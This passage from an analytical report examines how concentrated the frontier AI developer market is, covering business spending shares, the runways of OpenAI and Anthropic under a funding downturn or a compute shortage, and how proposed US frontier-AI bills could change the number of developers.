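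| Chatbot website visits | May 2026 | ChatGPT 52.7%, Gemini 27.3%, Claude 8.9% | 3,602 |
| Chatbot apps | January 2025 | ChatGPT 69.1%, Gemini 14.7%, Grok 1.6% | 4,993 |
| Chatbot apps | Early 2026 | ChatGPT 45.3%, Gemini 25.2%, Grok 15.2% | 2,918 |
| Business spending on models | 2023 | OpenAI 50%, Anthropic 12%, Google 7% | 2,693 |
| Business spending on models | 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 |
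| Business spending on models | 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 4,067 |

The leading developer changed between 2023 and 2025, but concentration stayed about the same. If anything it fell, because the 2023 figure leaves out the 31% of spending that went to other developers and so understates concentration that year. The rise in 2026 is much too large to be explained by spending missing from the table, since the missing 12% in 2025 would add only 144 points even if one company had received all of it.

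Google's drop in share is surprising because it still has one of the best models. Its sales probably still grew. Menlo estimates that total business spending on using AI rose 5.4-fold in a year, to an annual rate of $177 billion. If spending on direct access to models grew as fast, Google's sales of that access rose about 2.3-fold. Training costs have grown faster than that, but Google can withstand the gap more easily than a stand-alone company could.

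Menlo, an Anthropic investor, prefaced the report that ranked the company first with a note congratulating "the team at Anthropic" on the flotation. The figures are also less exact than they look. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, reports that the 2026 edition drew on a September survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers. For the 2025 edition, Tully and colleagues asked respondents how they divided their workloads among models, weighted the answers by the size of each business and compared the result with published accounts. A mid-year update by Menlo Ventures (2025) gave Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, but these are shares of usage rather than spending, so they don't belong in the same series.

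A survey by a rival investor, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), produced a very different result, with OpenAI receiving about 56% of large companies' spending on models. The Decoder notes that a16z has invested in OpenAI and surveyed only 100 executives, all at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. It also notes that these executives expected OpenAI to keep 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google.

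Each investor's survey ranks a company it has invested in first, though differences between the samples could explain this without any dishonesty. Menlo's sample includes start-ups that build on these models, many of them in coding, where Anthropic is strongest. The a16z sample contains only big companies, which often began with OpenAI, and the survey is older than Menlo's latest. Total revenue supports Menlo's ranking for late 2026, since Anthropic earned more than OpenAI in the third quarter even though OpenAI has far more consumer subscribers. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* also points to concentration, although its total covers only start-ups and therefore excludes Google.

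OpenAI still does better on other measures of business use. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, describes an August survey of 162 companies in which 33% named OpenAI as their main platform for building AI agents, 24% named Google and 11% named Anthropic. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, found OpenAI recovering in data from Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards. A business can build its agents with OpenAI's tools and still spend more on Claude for its programmers, so these results don't contradict Menlo's, but they make it less likely that Anthropic's lead is permanent.

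Open-weight models have gained users but not much revenue. In Menlo's data, their share of US companies' usage rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%, because their average price dropped to $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. 岳 puts Moonshot's share of open-weight spending at 61% and that of Meta's Llama at 7%. Moonshot, by far the most successful of the followers, therefore receives about 2.4% of what US companies spend on models.

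### Companies that use several models

Concentrated spending threatens competition less if customers can easily switch. Asoni and colleagues surveyed 323 people in May 2025, mostly managers and executives, and found that 87% of respondents' organisations used generative AI. Of the 281 who answered a question about models, 80.4% used more than one, and 38.4% used four or more. Technology companies were the most likely to use more than one (91.2%) and manufacturers the least likely (68.8%). Among those that used only one, more than half used ChatGPT.

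The sample is weak. Respondents came from the mailing list of a Harvard institute for digital business, and only 0.5% of the people on it replied, which implies about 65,000 invitations. People who join such a list and answer a survey probably try more AI tools than most. One of the researchers joined an Anthropic advisory council after the team collected the data, and the other three had advised technology companies on competition cases, including Microsoft over its hiring of Inflection's staff. The result would change little with a bias of a few points, but a sample this selective could be off by far more.

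A company can also subscribe to four developers' models and still send nearly all its work to one. In Marshall's survey, 69% of the companies that had OpenAI's agent tools made them their main platform, but only 38% of those that had Anthropic's did. Keeping several subscriptions helps a trailing developer that releases a better model, because the customer already has an account, but it doesn't guarantee that developer any revenue in the meantime.

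### How the early forecasts turned out

In an early 2023 investor presentation obtained by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later rounds. So far that prediction looks too strong. By Globaia's count, the top score on Epoch's index has passed from one lab to another 12 times since GPT-4's release. Meta recovered from a failed model in about a year, and Moonshot came within weeks of the leader on one general index.

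However, the forecast was about what happens after 2026, so it could still come true. It was right that the leaders would be hard to displace. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all training large models before the presentation, and no company founded since has kept up with them. They may also be further ahead than their public models suggest. Axios reported that the leading labs had stronger systems they had not yet released, including some they considered too sensitive to release.

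In the memo they used to raise money in 2023, Mistral's founders predicted an oligopoly and offered investors an open, European alternative to the American companies. The market has since concentrated as they expected. According to Menlo, the three largest suppliers' share of business spending rose from 69% in 2023 to 88% in 2025 and 95% in 2026. But Mistral has so far not gained the place in the oligopoly that its founders expected. In 2025 it shared the remaining 12% with Meta, Cohere and many smaller companies, and by 2026 the share left for companies outside the top three had fallen to 5%.

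A Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting protection from competitors, and expected free models to catch up. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, finds that the engineer was right about individual models. Open models have trailed closed ones by only three or four months on average since 2023, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen about tenfold a year. On the marketplace OpenRouter, open models' share of paid usage rose from 32% in January 2026 to 70% in October.

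But closed models still took 72% of the money spent there. They cost 4.3 times as much per token as open ones in January and 6.2 times in October. Nicolas attributes this to the speed of releases. Anthropic and OpenAI bring out a new model about every eight weeks, so by the time an open model matches one of theirs, they are already selling a better one. This is plausible, but the growing price gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gap also widens when customers move to smaller, cheaper open models, even if nobody's opinion of the best closed model has changed. Anthropic's gross margin is stronger evidence, because a seller of interchangeable goods could not keep so much of its revenue. Nicolas puts the margin at between 65% and 85%, depending on how one treats payments to cloud companies and the cost of free users.

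The engineer was also wrong about who would catch up. The memo gave much of the credit to individuals adapting small models on cheap hardware, but well-funded companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai make the open models that now come closest to catching up.

The LessWrong post *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?* made the boldest prediction about how many developers would remain. It suggested that mergers and joint ventures might reduce about a dozen major companies to two or three within two years. The post mentions Safe Superintelligence, which was founded in June 2024, so those two years cannot have ended before June 2026. Its examples of possible groups were xAI with Meta, Anthropic with Google and Safe Superintelligence, and OpenAI with Microsoft and Apple. None of these mergers has happened, though xAI has merged with SpaceX.

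Counting only developers with at least a tenth of the market, or only those within three months of the best model, still gives about three today. This is weak evidence for the post's forecast, which was about mergers, because the count was already about three before any merger. The post was right that competitors could copy OpenAI's methods within 6 to 12 months, and concluded from this that only computing power would matter and that companies would have to pool it.

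One reply to the post was more accurate. The commenter argued that if AI did well enough to justify a $200 billion training system, it would probably also earn enough for a company to finance the system alone, and that if it did less well, companies would pause instead of merging. Anthropic's recent fundraising fits the first case fairly well. Another commenter argued that a fast follower, a company willing to accept a delay, doesn't need a partner.

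Some forecasters have reviewed their own predictions. The European think tank cep had warned of a winner-takes-all market. Two years later, it concluded that competition among model developers was notably stronger than it had expected, and that computing power was the more serious bottleneck.

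## What a funding downturn or a compute shortage would do

A developer can drop out of the frontier because it runs out of money or because it can't get enough computing power. In a funding downturn, investors stop covering developers' losses, demand for chips weakens, and long contracts to buy computing power become a burden. In a compute shortage, developers have money but can't find enough chips or electricity to spend it on, and the same contracts protect the companies that signed them.

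### The finances of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are the largest developers with no other business to support them. Their finances now look very different.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss that quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cash flow | $45 billion outflow expected in 2026 | $3.9 billion inflow in the first half |
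| Cash | About $130 billion at the end of September | $131 billion before its flotation, which raised about $81 billion more |
| Commitments to buy computing power | About $750 billion | $750 billion to $895 billion |

Accounts of OpenAI's growth seem to conflict. Pejic puts its revenue growth at about 50% a quarter, and Parekh put its annualised revenue at about $70 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports roughly $50 billion at the end of November and no growth in two months.

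Timing explains most of the difference. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion between the second and third quarters, and that annualised revenue had already reached about $50 billion by the end of September. OpenAI expected the figure to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) instead treats the $20 billion difference as a shortfall that already existed in October.

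The year-end reading fits the numbers better. Steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would have brought OpenAI to about $63 billion by the end of November. $50 billion is 20% below that, matching the gap Forlini reports between OpenAI's revenue and its internal target. A flat fourth quarter would also bring total 2026 revenue to about $35 billion, in line with OpenAI's latest forecast. So the best current estimate is $50 billion, after growth of almost half in the third quarter and none since. But two flat months after a poorly received model are weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure.

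OpenAI's third-quarter loss is also reported as two different figures. The lower one, $10.9 billion, excludes $2.6 billion of stock compensation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The revenue comparison slightly favors Anthropic, which counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, but this difference can't explain why OpenAI's loss was 24 times as large.

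Anthropic's compute commitments are at least as big as OpenAI's, though OpenAI's get more attention. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found at least $475 billion of cloud contracts in Anthropic's prospectus, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion, and Parekh puts it at about $895 billion. OpenAI is more exposed because it has less revenue and much larger losses.

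### From a lower valuation to an exit

OpenAI's latest fundraising resembles the first stage of a downturn, though only for one company. OpenAI cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion, sought a lower valuation, and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November.

A lower valuation does limited direct damage. If OpenAI sells $20 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it gives up 1.6% of the company, and at half that valuation it gives up 3.2%. The indirect effects could be worse. Staff who lose faith in the shares may want cash instead, and replacing $2.6 billion of quarterly share pay would cost OpenAI about $10 billion a year. Borrowing instead of selling shares would not be easy, because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

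With less new capital, a developer has to meet its commitments from sales, which are much less certain than the commitments. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, many of whom can leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services, about 2% of what Anthropic has promised its cloud suppliers. Anthropic owes the suppliers much of what it promised no matter how little computing it uses. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign fixed multi-year deals, which would slowly reduce the mismatch.

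Research is the obvious thing to cut. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers. A developer with similar costs could cut four-fifths of its computing bill by stopping research and keep most of its revenue for a while. The first sign of trouble at a frontier developer would therefore probably be a smaller or delayed training run, long before any bankruptcy. The company might even report a profit that year, but the profit would not last if Patel is right that margins last about two months after a developer stops training.

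Long-term contracts for computing power could delay exits from the frontier and bunch them together. A developer that has to pay for chips anyway saves nothing by leaving them idle. It could recover some of the money by renting them out, but in a general downturn other developers would be trying to do the same. It may therefore decide to keep training and stay at the frontier until it can't pay its suppliers at all.

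Some contracts are more flexible. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. At the full rate, these payments are nearly two-fifths of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter.

A developer that still can't pay could be rescued by investors or suppliers, sell itself, or retreat to selling the models it already has. SpaceX's purchase of xAI was both a sale and a rescue. OpenAI would be much harder to buy. After an 80% fall from $1.25 trillion, it would still cost $250 billion, and the buyer would also take on its computing commitments. Only a few companies could afford that, and most of them are competitors or suppliers of OpenAI whose bids would face merger review. New money from a supplier, in return for shares or a longer contract,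 seems more likely than an outright purchase.

### How long the money would last

A company's runway is its cash divided by its yearly cash loss. New funding lengthens it:

runway = cash / (yearly cash loss − new funding per year)

OpenAI has about $130 billion. It expects to lose $40 billion in cash in 2027, after $45 billion in 2026 and $8 billion in 2025, according to 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026). If late fundraising roughly covers the last quarter's losses, OpenAI would still have $130 billion at the start of 2027. If it then raised $20 billion a year and kept losing $40 billion a year, its cash would last 130 / (40 − 20) = 6.5 years. If new funding halved to $10 billion a year, its cash would last 130 / (40 − 10) = 4.3 years.

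Those figures are probably too optimistic, because the yearly loss is unlikely to stay at $40 billion. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI projected in July a total cash outflow of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. If that total still holds, the outflow would average about $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030. The forecast for 2027 also assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion, more than twice the current annual rate. If revenue were 20% lower and costs did not change, the loss that year would be $61 billion.

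| New funding per year | Loss stays at $40 billion | Loss rises to $64 billion from 2028 | Revenue 20% short, loss of $61 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 6.5 years | 3.5 years | 3.2 years |
| $10 billion | 4.3 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| None | 3.3 years | 2.4 years | 2.1 years |

A 20% shortfall in revenue shortens the runway more than halving new funding does. The last column somewhat overstates the harm, since a developer with fewer sales also spends less on serving customers. Still, weak sales are probably the greater danger to OpenAI, and they would also discourage investors.

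With its loss rising and its funding halved, OpenAI would run out of money in late 2029, just before the date many forecasts use. It would have to change course well before then, because no company can safely run its cash down to zero. But it could raise more than $20 billion a year if it went public successfully.

The calculation also leaves out OpenAI's partners. OpenAI's July presentation included about $856 billion for computing and infrastructure, roughly three times its projected cash outflow. Revenue is meant to cover part of the difference, and partners are financing much of the construction. If those partners lost access to credit, OpenAI would have to find more of the money itself or make do with less computing power.

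Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, so at that rate it would not run out of money. Its risk lies in its $475 billion of cloud contracts. If these ran for five years on average, they would cost $95 billion a year, more than its current annualised revenue of $81 billion. Anthropic can pay that if it keeps growing, and it tells investors in its prospectus that it must keep growing.

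### Developers with profitable parents

A funding downturn should first hurt companies that depend on outside capital. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the largest technology firms have enough money to absorb short-term losses while they try out products.

The distinction became less clear in 2026. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed both Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they were spending more on running costs, new buildings and equipment than they took in. In June, Google was already planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Google and Meta are therefore competing for some of the same capital as OpenAI.

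Alphabet and Meta could cut back with less damage than OpenAI. Both make profits from advertising and spend more than those profits on data centres. If lenders became nervous, each could slow construction, return to positive cash flow and go on training models with the chips it has. OpenAI's operations lose money even before it builds anything, and the largest cost it can cut quickly is the research that keeps it at the frontier. The argument that outside-funded developers suffer first therefore still holds, but only for perhaps a year or two, because a developer that stops adding chips while others continue will soon fall behind.

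In a downturn, a profitable parent company is more likely to survive than its AI laboratory. Meta could give up frontier models and remain a very large advertising business, and its shareholders might welcome the savings. It could also lease out the data centres, as it already does with some of them. A mild downturn might therefore lead Meta to give up frontier models sooner than OpenAI, which has no other large business to fall back on.

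Of the eight developers that pass the one-hundredth compute test, OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot have no other business to pay for their models if investors pull back. A downturn would also discourage newcomers. The middle case for January 2030 had about six survivors and two entrants, so a downturn that kept out both entrants would reduce the total from eight to six, even with no additional exits. If it also doubled the exit rate to 20% a year, the total would be about four, the same as in the low case.

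### Wheeler's railroad argument

Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, warns that after companies build too much in a boom and the weaker ones fail in the bust, the strongest will buy what is left unless regulators act first. In an earlier piece that PYMNTS summarises, Wheeler argued that a few firms already control the data, computing power and distribution that AI depends on. Those firms would be the natural buyers after a crash.

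The railroad history supports the general pattern. Tiarsmith (2026) recounts in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* that the failure of Jay Cooke's bank in 1873 bankrupted more than 100 American railroads and began a five-year depression. An interview by the writer Derek Thompson describes further crashes in the early 1880s and the 1890s, most of which began in the railroads. After the last crash, bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined many bankrupt lines into a few large systems.

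The largest wave of railroad mergers came more than 20 years after the crash of 1873, so an AI bust in 2027 could bankrupt several developers without producing that kind of consolidation by 2030.

Railway track also keeps its value for decades because it still connects the same cities after a bankruptcy, and whoever buys it may get a local monopoly. Andrej Danis at AlixPartners estimates that AI chips last only two or three years, so they could lose a third or more of their value during a year-long bankruptcy case. A model becomes outdated even faster. The most durable things a failed developer might own or control are data-centre buildings and grid connections, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs.

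Lenders seem well aware that AI chips may not hold their value. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a proposed $36 billion deal in which a separate company would borrow money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, was to support their resale value for the most senior lenders, who would not need that support if the chips reliably held their value.

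Fast ageing weakens Wheeler's analogy because it leaves strong firms less to absorb, since they could hire a failed developer's researchers and buy newer chips. It also strengthens the analogy, because it forces a quick sale and only companies with cash on hand can buy quickly. On balance, the number of developers would still fall, but probably more through hiring and cancelled contracts than through mergers like those that followed the railroad busts.

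### Whether a bust could help newcomers

A bust could also make computing power cheap. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares the boom with the laying of fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, which ended in huge losses for investors. In a similar AI crash, utilities and infrastructure funds could cheaply buy assets that would power the next period of growth. The new owners would need customers, and a start-up with modest funds could rent far more computing power than it can today.

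If the rental price of chips halved in a bust, incumbents with long contracts might still be paying the old price while newcomers paid the new one. This is probably the best reason to expect a bust to bring new developers into the field.

Three things limit the effect:

- The incumbents could also rent at the new price for anything beyond their commitments, so cheap computing would reduce the absolute cost of a good model more than the cost of catching up.
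- Fibre lasts for decades, like railroad track, but cheap chips would be out of date within a few years.
- The newcomer would have to raise money in the same market that had just ruined other developers.

Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that a bust probably wouldn't spread the benefits widely, because the conditions that spread them after earlier booms are missing. It says open-weight models could be an exception, remaining useful after a bust as cable did after the fibre bust. They don't wear out, and anyone with enough chips can build on them.

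A bust might even increase the number of developers near the frontier for a time. If the three leaders all postponed their next models by six months, a developer six months behind could catch up at its current pace, provided it could still fund its work. The frontier, measured by months behind the best model, might then include five or six developers instead of three. A shock that hit only one leader would reduce the number, because the others would keep advancing. OpenAI's troubles in late 2026 look more like a shock to one leader, since Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the same month.

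### A shortage of computing power

Running a frontier model takes chips, memory, electricity and a data centre, and a shortage of any one makes the others less useful. *Commodification of Intelligence* (Gryc, 2026) lists electricity as a bottleneck alongside chips and memory, and notes that a large data centre can cost well over $10 billion. A developer that gets the money may still wait a year or more for construction.

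In a shortage, computing power goes first to whoever reserved it. Suppose three developers each want 50 units and suppliers have 100 in total. If two have contracts for 45 each, the third gets 10, even if it would pay more. Without contracts, each might have had about 33. The third developer could therefore miss a generation of models even if it is well run and well funded.

A developer short of compute can try to pay a premium for other companies' capacity. In July, SpaceX was leasing its two Colossus data centres for over $2 billion a month, well above what smaller providers charged, according to Gryc. This favours rich developers, so a chip shortage could still hurt those with the least cash.

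The supply of computing power is growing unevenly, according to Epoch AI's data. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, while Google has its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s. That was twice the computing power shipped in the previous quarter. At the efficiency assumed for Grok 4's training run, the TPUs shipped in the third quarter could repeat that run in about a week.

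Some of Google's TPU chips are for other companies' models. Broadcom is due to supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity between 2027 and 2031, nearly twice what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. In a severe shortage, Google would have to choose between its own models and its customers' orders. The contracts limit that choice only for capacity already promised.

Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If two developers started with equal spending and grew at those rates, the slower one would be spending 42% as much as the faster one after three years. Neither rate can last that long. At its current rate, Anthropic's annualised bill of nearly $40 billion would reach about $2.5 trillion by late 2029, so a lack of money, chips or electricity will force the company to slow down. A shortage matters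 most when that happens, because it determines which developers slow down first.

In a funding downturn, Anthropic could use the 90-day clause in its contract with SpaceX to stop paying within three months. SpaceX could use the same clause during a compute shortage to take the capacity back for Grok or lease it to a higher bidder.

There is little evidence that a compute shortage alone removes developers. None of the exits since 2023 was clearly caused by a lack of chips. Chinese developers have worked for years with fewer advanced chips because of US export rules, and Moonshot and Z.ai are still within about six months of the best model. Their experience suggests that scarcity is more likely to keep a developer behind than to close it, though being kept behind counts as an exit on the three-month measure.

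### Whether suppliers would keep their customers alive

Suppliers have good reasons to want several customers. If only two developers bought most of the world's AI chips, they could bargain hard over the price, and a market led by Google would depend more on TPUs than on Nvidia's products. Cloud companies also benefit from having several developers as customers, because developers spend much of the money they raise on rented computing.

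According to Gryc, Nvidia may act on this interest by investing in a start-up, giving it priority for chips and promising to buy any computing power it can't use. Gryc compares this with oil trading, where a trader guarantees to buy a new well's output so that a bank will lend the money to drill. The guarantee makes sense because the trader can sell the oil to somebody else.

Suppliers can probably prevent one failure in an otherwise healthy market, but not several in a bad one. With orders of about $1 trillion waiting, Nvidia can let a customer fail and resell that customer's computing power. In a bust, the computing power would be hard to resell and many customers would call on Nvidia's guarantees at once, so Nvidia would have more reason to save them but less ability to do so.

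The same news can also hurt both sides. On 4 December, after the report of OpenAI's flat revenue, shares in Nvidia fell 8% and those in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%. It is hard to say how much of this was due to OpenAI, because there had been a Senate hearing involving Nvidia's chief executive the day before.

Google sells computing to Anthropic, but its models also compete with Claude. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a large customer, though its own models might pick up some of Anthropic's sales. A supplier with no frontier model has a simpler reason to help a struggling developer. Even then, support that keeps the developer in business may not pay for the next training run, which it needs to stay at the frontier.

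### Signs to watch

| Sign | Funding downturn | Compute shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Price of renting AI chips | Falls | Rises |
| Sales of new shares | Smaller, later or at lower valuations | Little direct change |
| Computing contracts | Developers cancel, delay or sublet them | Developers sign earlier and for longer |
| Delayed training runs | Happen while chips are easy to rent | Happen while the developer still has plenty of cash |
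| Treatment of customers | Higher prices and less free use | Usage limits even for customers who pay well |
| Developers in most danger | Those with large losses and fixed commitments | Those without long contracts or their own chips |

The rental price of chips is the most useful sign for telling a funding downturn from a compute shortage, because a downturn would lower it and a shortage would raise it. The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates in the same week that it published *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). That fits weakening demand better than a general shortage. Rates can also fall because newer chips have made older ones less attractive, so the price of the latest chips is a better guide than an average.

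Share prices are harder to interpret. Anthropic's rose by about a third in the week to 1 December, from about $82 to more than $110, partly because an index of large companies had added it. OpenAI's IPO, planned for 2027, should be more informative. If the IPO fails while Anthropic can still raise money easily, the problem is probably OpenAI's own results. If neither company can raise money and rental rates keep falling, a general downturn has begun.

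## How regulation and government action could change the number

Governments can push the number of frontier developers down or up. Compliance costs weigh more on small developers than on large ones, and a government that can block releases can hold back one developer while its rivals continue. Merger control can stop one developer from buying another, and public money can sustain developers that the market would not support. The US proposals of late 2026 mostly concern compliance costs and control over releases.

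### What a compliance cost does to a small developer

Suppose full compliance costs $50 million a year in safety staff, auditors, testing and lawyers. That is 10% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.1% for one earning $50 billion, which is about OpenAI's present size.

Compliance is another fixed cost, but a small one compared with training. OpenAI's research computing, at roughly $25 billion in 2026, costs about 500 times as much. A compliance cost of this size is very unlikely to push out a company already at the frontier, but it could matter to a start-up still trying to get there.

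The result depends on whether there is a threshold and what type it is. The last row uses assumed costs of $2 million for basic reporting, $15 million for reporting plus an annual audit, and $50 million for the full set of duties.

| Who has to comply | Cost to a developer earning $500 million | Cost to a developer earning $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% of revenue | 0.1% |
| Developers earning more than $500 million | Nothing | 0.1% |
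| Developers that train above 10²⁶ FLOP, if both do | 10% | 0.1% |
| The same, if the smaller developer stays below the line | Nothing | 0.1% |
| Everyone, with duties that rise with size | 0.4% or 3% | 0.1% |

A revenue threshold protects small companies, but a developer that earns one dollar over it owes the whole $50 million. If the developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $250 million of revenue to be as well off as before. Raising the amount in tiers as revenue grows makes each jump smaller.

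A compute threshold favours developers that follow the leaders using less compute. Kimi K2.5 used about one-seventeenth of 10²⁶ FLOP, so Moonshot could have trained it without crossing a threshold set at that level. A start-up would need about 20,000 H100 chips for five months to cross it, which would cost roughly $146 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A $50 million compliance bill would add about a third to that cost.

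### Who the US proposals would cover

The bill with the clearest thresholds is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
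- **Large frontier developers** also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. They must publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for an annual audit.
- **Very large frontier developers** have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. They must also retain a licensed outside organisation that assesses them continuously.

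The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies. A start-up could therefore train a very capable model without facing the most expensive duties. The tiers also count affiliates, so a laboratory inside a rich company cannot qualify as a small one.

An earlier draft, from June, applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Canary Institute's writer called this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, because a lab with billions of dollars and no sales would have had no obligations under the draft. The July bill closed this loophole for basic reporting but kept a revenue test in both upper tiers. Safe Superintelligence could spend all of the roughly $8 billion it has raised and remain in the lowest tier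 as long as it sold nothing.

Two features of the July bill could hurt small developers. The first is its compute threshold, which stays at 10²⁶ operations unless a new Commerce Department official raises it, even as computing gets cheaper. If Epoch AI is right that more than 200 models will exceed that threshold by 2030, basic reporting would eventually reach many companies nowhere near the frontier. The second is that fines are capped at a fixed sum regardless of company size, $1 million per violation per day for most duties. A single violation fined at the maximum for a year would take 73% of revenue from the $500 million developer and 0.7% from the $50 billion one, although a regulator would probably ask for less from a small company.

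Trahan outlined a revised version of the July bill in November. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, the revision sets a federal floor that states can exceed, whereas the July bill would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The revision is worse for a small developer, which may have to satisfy several regulators. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

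The other two bills give government more say over individual models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, let the Commerce Secretary block a release, and make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) applies these duties to "frontier labs" without giving a size threshold.

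Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, is much less strict. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the government could block a model under the bill only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In a separate policy outline, Anthropic proposed exempting start-ups based on their revenue or research spending.

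The White House is already acting without a new statute. Its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the force, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would effectively put the administration's current approach to approving releases into law. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has instead proposed a standards body. Such a body could help newcomers by giving them ready-made tests, or shut them out if incumbents wrote tests that newcomers could not afford.

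| Proposal | Who is covered | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 | Probable effect on entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Reports for all; audits and continuous assessment for the largest | In committee; revised version outlined | Small |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Approval before release | Introduced 3 December | Could be large if approval is slow |
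| SAFE AI Act | Frontier labs | Government testing, safety standards and liability | Discussion draft | Depends on the threshold and on liability |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers; its separate outline exempts start-ups | Lighter evaluation; a court must agree to a block | Leaked; Anthropic says it will revise it | Small |
| White House vetting | Frontier developers | Outside auditors and, in practice, approval | Executive action without a new statute | Depends on officials' discretion |
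| Hassabis's standards body | Whoever joins, or whoever a law names | Shared standards | A proposal with no legal force | Depends on who writes the tests |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI because they want to protect their own jurisdictions. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

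### How a blocked release affects the field

Delays could reduce the number of developers more than the cost of paperwork would. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and for another 90 days on a final finding, a total of about four and a half months. A developer level with the leaders would fall outside the three-month limit if it had to stop development for that long while the others continued. An order that only blocked release would set a developer back less, because the company could keep training its next model.

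The order would have this effect only if it singled out one developer. If all developers wait equally long for approval, the gaps between them stay the same.

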